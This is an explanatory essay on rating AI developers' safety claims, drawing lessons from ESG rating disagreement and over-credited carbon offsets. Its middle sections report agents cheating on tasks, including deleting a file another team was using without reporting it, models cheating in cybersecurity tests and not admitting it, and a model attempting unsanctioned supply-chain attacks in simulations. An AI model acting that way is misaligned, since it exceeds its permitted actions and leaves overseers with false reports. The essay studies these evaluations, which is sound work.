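Some companies may have promised little. The July 2023 version of the White House voluntary commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so, read literally, it placed no obligations on a company whose models never overtook the leading ones. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company on its flagship model.

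The scores stop at December 31, 2024, so they don't cover the companies' current models or later policy changes. They also don't show whether a company changed its behavior because of the commitments.

### How often agents cheat

A reader can look for evidence that doesn't come from the developer in outside tests of how its models behave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

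Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, and its confidence interval, 1.2% to 7.8%, almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

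Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also publishes the full results, so other researchers can check the averages.

### A greenwashing score for four companies

We can use these rates to try Yu and colleagues' formula on AI developers. Performance is the percentage of runs without cheating. For disclosure, we use invented scores of 70 for OpenAI, 80 for Anthropic, 60 for Google and 30 for xAI. The formula takes one performance figure per company, and we have rates for two Google models, so the table shows the results first with Gemini 4 Neon and then with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

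| Company | Disclosure (invented) | Runs without cheating | Score using Gemini 4 Neon | Score using Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70 | 99.2% | −0.18 | −0.44 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 95.9% | +0.42 | +0.12 |
| Google | 60 | 92.0% or 37.2% | −0.34 | +1.04 |
| xAI | 30 | 49.1% | +0.10 | −0.72 |

With Neon, for example, performance averages 84.05 with a standard deviation of 23.5, and disclosure averages 60 with a standard deviation of 21.6. Anthropic has 80 for disclosure and 95.9 for performance, so its score is (80 − 60)/21.6 − (95.9 − 84.05)/23.5, or about 0.42.

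Switching Google's model to Flash moves Google from the lowest greenwashing score to the highest. It also moves xAI from slight greenwasher to the lowest score, though nothing about xAI has changed. Google's result with Flash is so poor that it lowers the average, which makes xAI look better by comparison. In a sample of thousands of companies, one unusual result would hardly affect the others' scores.

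No model is the obvious choice. Neon is newer, but someone whose company uses Flash will care about Flash. An average weighted by use would be better, but Google would have to publish how much people use each model for this kind of work.

The formula also handles extreme results badly in such a small group. With four companies, none can be more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. In the Neon version, xAI's performance is already at −1.49. If Grok 4.7 had cheated in every run instead of about half, that figure would have moved only to −1.50.

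Even with perfect data, the score would be a poor guide to safety. In the Neon version, Anthropic ranks as the worst greenwasher because it has the highest invented disclosure score, while xAI, whose model cheats about 12 times as often, scores lower because it says less. A company that makes few claims has few to contradict, however its models behave. For four companies, showing the two columns side by side is simpler and more informative than subtracting one from the other.

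### Other tests, other rankings

The ranking also depends on which behavior we count as performance. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. A company could truthfully advertise whichever of the two results suited it.

Researchers can report very different rates of cheating even on the same benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of one cybersecurity benchmark. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another team found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models and found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the audits covered different models and NIST's figure includes failed attempts. But a developer that could choose its auditor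 would still have a lot of influence over the reported rate.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and threatened them with automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under the strictest instructions. Anyone who publishes a cheating rate therefore needs to publish the instructions the models were given.

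The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports its rates as minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models wasn't reliable either, since they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

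A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even for closely related models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version made unauthorized attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result measures what the model attempted rather than what a customer would have seen.

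### When a safety score measures capability

A test can carry the label "safety" and still mostly measure how capable a model is. In 2024 Ren and colleagues checked how common this was:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a range of capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most, to give each model one capability score. This component captured about 71% of the variation.
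3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched (Spearman's correlation). A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
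| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking acts in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with capability than capability benchmarks typically did with each other. The more capable models did better on ETHICS but worse on the two tests of behavior, which suggests that knowing what is right is different from doing it.

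The choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Suppose one model is 50% confident in its answers and gets 50% right, while another is 90% confident and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The second model appears better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

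An improvement on a safety benchmark can be valuable even if scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. But the developer may have achieved this just by training a bigger model, which may also be more dangerous if someone misuses it. Including such a benchmark in a decoupling score would give the companies with the most capable models the best "safety performance" and make their claims look better supported than they are.

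Ren and colleagues tested models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now well out of date, so their percentages don't describe current models. Their method still works, and someone could apply it to Gray Swan's results. AISI checked whether cheating correlates with capability and found no correlation in its own tests, which suggests that a cheating rate reflects something about how a developer trained its model. As Ren and colleagues point out, though, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. A test that gave models random scores would also have a low correlation.

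*Safety Washing*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes another way scores can mislead. It uses the term for evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe models are in real use, describes five mechanisms that can cause this, and proposes a Safety Washing Index, a set of criteria for auditors. A benchmark could pass Ren and colleagues' check and still overestimate safety if models behaved well in the test for reasons that didn't apply outside it. Gray Swan removes one such reason by keeping its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Finding out whether Gray Swan's cheating rates predict what agents do at work would require comparing them with records of real use, most of which belong to the developers and their customers.

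## Reading independent ratings that disagree

Most people will never see records of how AI agents behave at work, so many will rely on someone else's rating of the developer. Investors have long relied on ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings in a similar way, and the agencies that sell them often disagree about the same company.

### Six agencies, 924 companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. Credit raters all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, while ESG raters each decide what good performance means.

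The agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social and 0.53 for environmental performance. A company in the top 10% at one agency could be below average at another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.55 across all six agencies, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions.

The agencies disagreed about some plain facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the agencies' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. Two agencies' lobbying scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

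### Scope, measurement and weights

Two agencies can disagree because one counts lobbying and the other doesn't (scope), because one judges labor practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases (measurement), or because one cares more about labor practices than the other does (weights). Berg and colleagues separated these sources in three steps:

1. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score.
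2. They used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each category. The resulting formulas explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the agencies' actual ratings.
3. They split the gap between each pair of ratings into the three sources.

Suppose Agency A gives a mining company 1.0 for water and 0.5 for lobbying, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its rating is 0.80. Agency B gives the company 0.2 for water, with a weight of 0.4, and ignores lobbying, so its rating is 0.08. The gap of 0.72 breaks down as follows:

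- **Scope:** only A counts lobbying, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- **Measurement:** if both agencies gave water a weight of 0.5, their different water scores would still produce a gap of 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.40.
- **Weights:** the remaining 0.12 comes from the different weights they give water.

Berg and colleagues did this for every company and calculated how much each source contributed to the variation in the gaps.

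| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |

The last pair is a useful check on the method. MSCI owns KLD, so the two probably use similar data and, as expected, they differ mainly in what they cover.

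The finding that weights matter little is firmer than the split between measurement and scope. Using another statistical method, Berg and colleagues found that measurement and scope were about equally important. The split also depends on how broad the categories are. Someone could reasonably call staff turnover and court cases two different topics, which would move that disagreement from measurement to scope.

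### The rater effect

Part of the measurement problem is a halo effect, which Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. An agency that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in others. The company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Allowing for each agency's overall view of each company raised this to 62%.

Berg and colleagues suggest, but don't establish, that the cause may be analysts specializing in companies rather than topics, so that their general impression of a company affects every score. They also learned from S&P Global that some agencies won't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question blank, however well the company performs. A company that ignores questionnaires would then score badly in many categories.

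Changing the weights can't correct the error when an agency scores a company too high in every category. If every score is 0.3 too high, any weighted average of them will also be 0.3 too high, as long as the weights add up to 1.

### Picking the best of six

Because these ratings disagree, a company that spends money to improve its score with one agency may see no change at another, which weakens its reason to spend. If its executives' pay depends on one rating, they can raise that rating while neglecting problems it doesn't measure.

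In credit markets, companies pay the agencies that rate them and may shop around for a lenient one. Berg and colleagues argue that this problem doesn't apply to ESG ratings, because investors pay for them. But a company can still choose which rating to advertise.

A company that is exactly average on whatever the six agencies measure in common can still get a high rating from one of them. If each pair of ratings correlates at 0.54 and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of its six ratings will on average be 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than about 80% of companies receive. The company could truthfully advertise that rating alone, so a reader who sees one good rating in an advertisement should look up the others.

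### What noisy ratings are good for

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that investors should not discard the ratings. They estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a score. To isolate the signal, they predicted each agency's ratings from those of up to seven others, then compared the predictions with stock returns. The predictions were more than twice as strongly linked to returns as the raw ratings were.

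This is good evidence that the agencies have detected something in common, but weaker evidence that it is ethical conduct, because they could all be favoring companies that publish long reports.

Combining ratings can reduce the noise. If 40% of the variation in each rating is signal and the agencies' errors are independent, the signal's share of the variation in an average of *n* ratings is

signal share = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/*n*)

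The figure is 40% for one rating and 80% for an average of six, but the real improvement is probably smaller. Berg and colleagues warned in 2022 that averaging may be problematic because the rater effect makes the errors non-random.

*The Signal in the Noise* opposes forcing agencies to use one method, because people disagree about what matters and companies would learn to game a fixed formula. It recommends standardizing what companies disclose and making agencies explain their methods.

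The EU has adopted part of this approach. Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, puts ESG rating agencies under the supervision of the EU's securities regulator and requires them to publish information about their methods, but lets them choose those methods. The UK passed legislation in 2025 to regulate ESG ratings too, but its regime won't start until 2028.

These rules should make it easier to see why two ratings differ, but they don't require the agencies to agree. They are also too new to have had much effect. Berg and colleagues' data come from 2014, with a check on 2017, so they can't show whether the disagreement has narrowed since.

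### Two ratings of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers on a wide range of safety practices, while the French nonprofit SaferAI rates only their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method and scores.

| | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI's ratings |
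|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nine companies, 37 indicators in six domains | Twelve companies, 65 criteria in four dimensions |
| Evidence | Public documents, news, benchmark results and a company survey, up to June 3, 2026 | The published frameworks only |
| Scale | F (0) to A+ (4.3) | 0% to 100% |
| Graders | Seven outside experts, who volunteered | SaferAI's own researchers |
| Publisher | A nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks | A nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management |

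Both organizations publish their ratings for free, so neither depends on selling them to investors or developers. Other conflicts of interest are still possible. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, then ranked it third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

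The Institute's graders are independent, but the Institute chose the indicators. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company that rejects this policy loses credit no matter how well it tests its models.

Five companies appear in both ratings:

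| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |

The Index gives OpenAI a C in its grade table but a C+ in its results text. The C fits the way the Index grades other companies. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, and Anthropic's 2.66 was not rounded up to a B-.

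The SaferAI scores are older. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also rates companies on its website, and the Future of Life Institute says SaferAI last updated those ratings in July 2026.

### One company, three very different scores

The Index's graders gave Anthropic's framework a B-, and SaferAI gave it 34%. SaferAI compares AI developers with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, so its 34% is not equivalent to a failing mark in school. So it makes more sense to compare how the two raters rank the companies than the marks they give.

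An older scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75%. Researchers there used an easier standard, checking companies against 42 policies from a list called "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety". Google DeepMind could therefore truthfully quote 75%, 20% or C, depending on the impression it wanted to make.

Overall grades also hide trade-offs. *The Signal in the Noise* objects that an average lets a company make up for treating one group badly by treating another well. The Index averages its six domains, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. That D+ was the highest grade any company got in the domain. For someone who cares mostly about existential safety, the domain grade is more useful than the overall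 grade.

### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind in one rating

SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each rating covers. They found that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Broader ratings also count other work, such as safety research and model cards.

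The Index's grades support this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta by only one step on safety frameworks (C to C-), the subject that both ratings cover, but by four steps on information sharing (B- to D+) and on current harms (C to D-). The two companies tied at D+ on frameworks in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out closer to the time of SaferAI's assessment.

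Differences in measurement can therefore explain little of the disagreement. The small difference on frameworks could come from the graders' judgment or from updates both companies have made to their frameworks since SaferAI's assessment.

Weights matter more here than they did for ESG ratings, because Meta leads Google DeepMind by only one point in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions a weight of 25%. Google DeepMind beats Meta by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, but trails on the other three. Raising the weight of risk treatment to 35%, and reducing the others equally, would put Google DeepMind ahead. The one-point difference is therefore not a sound basis for choosing between the two companies.

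### When raters read the same documents

For the five companies that both rate, the Index's overall scores correlate with SaferAI's at about 0.87, much higher than the 0.54 for ESG ratings. But five companies are too few to conclude much, and a single company that scores clearly below the others can raise the correlation considerably.

The two ratings also aren't fully independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, though its own experts assign the grades. If SaferAI overlooked an important passage in a framework, the Index's experts might never see it.

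More importantly, both rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. SaferAI takes the frameworks at face value. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

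Shared errors can make ratings look more reliable than they are. Suppose true differences in safety account for 50% of the variation in each of two ratings, mistakes in company documents that both raters accept account for 30%, and each rater's own mistakes account for 20%. The ratings would have a correlation of 0.80, although only half of their variation reflects safety. Averaging more such ratings would reduce the effect of the raters' own mistakes but not of the shared ones, so the share that reflects safety could never rise above 50/80, or about 63%.

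Without evidence from elsewhere, we can't tell how much of the actual 0.87 comes from shared documents. Gray Swan's tests of cheating by AI agents provide a little evidence, since they don't depend on company documents and also put OpenAI and Anthropic far ahead of xAI, but they cover only one kind of behavior.

A rater effect is possible here too. Anthropic had the highest grade, or tied for it, in all six of the Index's domains. It may have better practices, but graders who think well of a company could also give it the benefit of the doubt across domains. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't run the test that Berg and colleagues used. Publishing the grades without the graders' names would let them run it.

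### How developers have responded

When both organizations published ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that the ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account. This is fair to say of SaferAI's ratings, which leave out research and system cards by design. It is less convincing as a criticism of the Index, which counts safety research and invites companies to report practices they haven't made public.

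Five of the nine companies answered the Index's 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI had answered before, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The Index gives credit for answering, much as some ESG agencies penalize blank questionnaires, but the lost credit probably explains only a small part of xAI's fall. The graders also criticized xAI for gaps in its tests and over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of minors.

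Meta answered the survey, published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth to fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks. The ratings may have encouraged these changes, but the Future of Life Institute notes that approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU gave companies a stronger reason to act.

The ratings didn't stop companies from weakening their promises. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, although it had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did and now promises only to consider pausing, depending on their conduct.

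## Checking the baseline: the failure of carbon offsets

Anthropic's revised promise depends partly on its competitors' conduct, so anyone judging a decision not to pause would have to estimate what would happen if Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't. Many safety claims rest on a similar estimate of what would have happened anyway, known as a baseline. For example, a developer might say that its model adds no significant risk because people can already get the same help from existing tools. The history of carbon offsets shows in detail what can go wrong when the people who choose a baseline also profit from it.

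### How a project earns credits

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company that buys the credit can count it against its own emissions. Much of the dispute concerns forest projects known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), which earn credits in five steps:

1. A developer sets up a project, for example by paying for patrols in a forest.
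2. The developer forecasts how much forest would disappear without the project. This forecast is the baseline.
3. Some years later, the developer measures how much forest has actually disappeared.
4. An outside auditor, or verifier, checks the figures.
5. A registry issues the difference as credits. Verra runs the largest registry in the voluntary market.

Leaving out various deductions, the calculation is

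credits = (baseline loss − observed loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare

A hypothetical remote forest loses 200 hectares a year with or without an offset project, and releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each hectare lost. With an accurate baseline, the project would earn no credits. But if the developer bases its forecast on forest beside a highway and predicts a loss of 1,000 hectares, the project earns (1,000 − 200) × 400 = 320,000 credits a year. If the developer predicts 1,500 hectares, the project earns 520,000. The project saves no forest in either case, and an auditor who checked every satellite image of the forest would find no error in the observed loss.

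This project lacks additionality because its claimed benefit would have happened anyway. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more narrowly for carbon credits, where an activity is additional if it would not have happened without the money from selling them.

Even a project with an accurate baseline can fail through leakage, where the damage moves elsewhere, as when loggers leave a protected forest and cut down the one next to it. It can also fail on permanence, if the carbon it saved escapes later. Badgley (2026), in *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned*, reports that fires have burned over 25% of a project in Borneo that had generated 33.6 million credits. Based on an earlier fire there, Badgley estimates that the loss cancels about 556,000 of those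 credits. Registries keep a reserve of credits for such losses, but Verra had already put Rimba Raya's 3.8 million reserve credits on hold, so it isn't clear which credits will cover the fire.

### What other forests showed

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a forest without its project. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) estimated this from other forests, using a technique called synthetic control. For each of 27 REDD+ projects in six countries, they looked for areas without a project and weighted them so that their combined deforestation matched the project's in the years before it began. They then compared deforestation in the two after the project started.

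Only six of the 26 sites that passed West and colleagues' checks showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits, and by their own forecasts they could have generated up to 89 million by 2020. Replacing the forecasts with deforestation in the control areas left 5.5 million credits, or 6.2%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions. The version published in *Science* later that year covered 24 projects and had almost the same result.

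Probst and colleagues looked beyond forest projects. They pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which accounted for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimated that 812 million of these, about five in six, did not represent real emissions reductions.

| Project type | Share of credits backed by real reductions |
|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |
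| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% |

Some of these projects failed without anyone lying. Many American forest owners were judged against the average amount of carbon in their region's forests. Owners who had logged lightly for decades were already above that average, so they could earn credits without changing anything. Chinese wind farms earned most of their money from selling electricity. Even without the income from credits, the farms that received them were at least as profitable as other wind farms, so developers would probably have built them anyway. An Indian trial gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households. Of the households that received one, 40% also kept using their old stoves, and the trial found no significant drop in firewood use.

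The two zeros in the table are a little too harsh. The underlying studies found no statistically significant reductions, which Probst and colleagues counted as zero, although the studies could have missed a small effect. Other errors probably made the results too generous. For example, the estimate for avoided deforestation uses developers' figures for the carbon in each hectare, which one study found to be 23% to 30% above values in the scientific literature.

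### The argument over control areas

Verra (2023) objected that West and colleagues had studied only 24 of its 93 registered REDD projects, too few to support conclusions about the rest. Verra also argued that the synthetic controls might be wrong and that the developers' baselines, which drew on local knowledge, might be right. It pointed to 12 Brazilian projects that two research teams had each examined. One team found less forest loss than expected in 33% of them, and the other in 92%.

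The most detailed criticism came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One of them sat on a Verra advisory group, but readers can check their objections. They found that West and colleagues had compared a project in dense Congolese rainforest with four areas, three of which were mostly savanna woodland. They also found calculation errors, and said that correcting them should raise the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%.

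Their objection to the satellite data could matter more. If a map detects a share *d* of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share *f* of standing forest as cleared, then

measured difference = true difference × (*d* − *f*)

In one study of drier African countries, *d* was 0.19 and *f* was 0.08, so a project that had stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped only 11% of it. In wet tropical forests the figures were 0.83 and 0.002, so such a project would appear to have stopped 83%. The error could therefore ruin the results for some projects and barely affect others.

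Two studies from 2026 tested these objections. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. West co-authored the study, so it isn't fully independent of the original. The team checked a different satellite map from the one Mitchard and colleagues criticized, and found that it detected more deforestation inside the projects than the developers had reported. This doesn't show that the map West and colleagues used was accurate, but evaluations based on the other map also found over-crediting.

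The control areas that developers chose were easier to reach and less forested than the projects. Deforestation in them was 1.7 times as high as in the researchers' control areas, but with only 17 projects to compare, the difference was not statistically significant.

Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked whether researchers might have missed some local threat that made the project forests more vulnerable than they looked. The strongest factor they could measure was how easily people could reach a forest. A hidden factor equally strong would still leave 13 of 23 projects claiming more than they had achieved, and one three times as strong would leave six.

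Verra was right that many projects did some good. Swinfield and colleagues found that 36 of the 44 had reduced deforestation. But together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported, with a wide margin of error (5.4 to 26.5). Nine large issuers caused much of the excess, but even without them the claims were about four times too high.

### New rules and newer credits

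In November 2023 Verra released VM0048, a new method for projects that prevent unplanned deforestation. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, explains that independent data providers now map deforestation risk across a whole region and give each project a share of the expected loss. Developers can no longer pick their own reference forests, and baselines last six years instead of ten.

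Calyx Global expects 15 established Brazilian projects to receive about 40% fewer credits on average. If the typical project claimed about four times what it achieved, a 40% cut would still leave it claiming more than twice as much as it should. This is a rough guide, because the Brazilian projects may not be typical. Developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare, and the forecasts still rely on the future resembling the past.

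Some projects have avoided the new maps for now by applying for verification early. Calyx Global expected only three of nine applications in Peru and three Brazilian states to use the new maps.

Verra had not issued any credits under VM0048 by April 2026, so most of the recent evidence concerns older credits. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that only about 35 million of up to 228 million credits from 48 REDD+ projects were likely to represent real reductions. Moving from single projects to whole provinces doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation* (2026) evaluated a program in the Indonesian province of East Kalimantan and detected no statistically significant effect from 2019 to 2024.

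In February 2026, the United Nations approved the first credits from its new carbon market, for a cookstove project in Myanmar. eNCA's *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that civil war has at times forced auditors to rely on a few Zoom interviews. The project's operator says that its local staff monitor the stoves well. The UN body that supervises the credits will consider complaints about the project in February 2027.

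A more promising method measures the baseline as the project runs instead of forecasting it. In December 2025 Verra (2025) announced the first specially labelled credits under a forest management method that compares each project with similar forests and keeps updating the comparison from inventory data. If logging falls everywhere, the baseline falls too. Swinfield and colleagues want deforestation projects to adopt this approach, though they acknowledge that developers would find it harder to predict how many credits they would get.

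### Who gained from a high baseline

West told the science magazine Eos that the more "catastrophic" the baseline, the more credits a project can claim. Verra's older rules offered four approved methods, and Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that developers chose ones that produced higher estimates. Swinfield and colleagues also note that certification bodies had a financial interest in issuing more credits. The developers chose and paid the auditors who might have objected, as Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports.

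Buyers couldn't check the credits themselves and had little reason to complain about cheap ones. Before the EU banned "climate neutral" claims based on offsets, a company needed only a registry entry to support such a claim on a product.

As in Akerlof's "lemons" problem, honest sellers were at a disadvantage. Suppose two projects each spend $800,000 a year and really prevent 40,000 tonnes of emissions. One issues 40,000 credits and has to charge $20 apiece. The other uses an inflated baseline to issue 320,000 and can charge $2.50. Unless buyers can tell the credits apart, the second project will win most of the sales.

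The people harmed by the extra emissions were not part of the transaction, so the pressure to fix the problem came mainly from researchers and journalists. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* says that the market has since fallen to about a quarter of its 2022 value of $2 billion.

### Choosing a baseline for an AI model

An AI developer relies on a baseline when it says that a model poses "no significant added risk over existing tools" or is "safer than the previous model". The table uses invented figures for a new model that helps 15% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task.

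| Baseline | Novices who succeed | What the developer could truthfully say about the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 5% | It triples the success rate |
| The developer's previous model | 13% | It adds two percentage points |
| A rival's downloadable model | 15% | It adds no risk over existing tools |
| The previous model with its safeguards removed | 20% | It is a quarter less dangerous |

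The developer of a forest carbon project gains by exaggerating how much forest would have disappeared without it. An AI developer similarly gains by exaggerating how much dangerous help people can already get without its model, because the model then appears to add less risk.

The rival's model can still be a reasonable baseline. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, withholding the new one may prevent very little harm. But if the rival uses the same argument, both companies can truthfully say they have added nothing, even though the success rate has risen from 5% to 15%.

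Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a similar increase. If every new version raises the success rate by 15% of its previous value, the rate will have tripled after eight versions (1.15⁸ ≈ 3.06), even if the developer called each rise insignificant. A developer could reveal the total increase by also comparing every model with one fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

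The claim "safer than the previous model" has another weakness if it reflects only how often a model responds to disallowed requests, as OpenAI's 82% figure for GPT-4 does. A more capable model could respond less often but give more dangerous help when it does. Readers would also need to know how useful the harmful answers were.

### A baseline from a laboratory

Most people who estimate how much AI adds to biological risk have to guess what novices could do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

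Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). This is no evidence that AI helped people finish. It may have helped with the intermediate steps, since the AI group did better at 21 of 22. That group also did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

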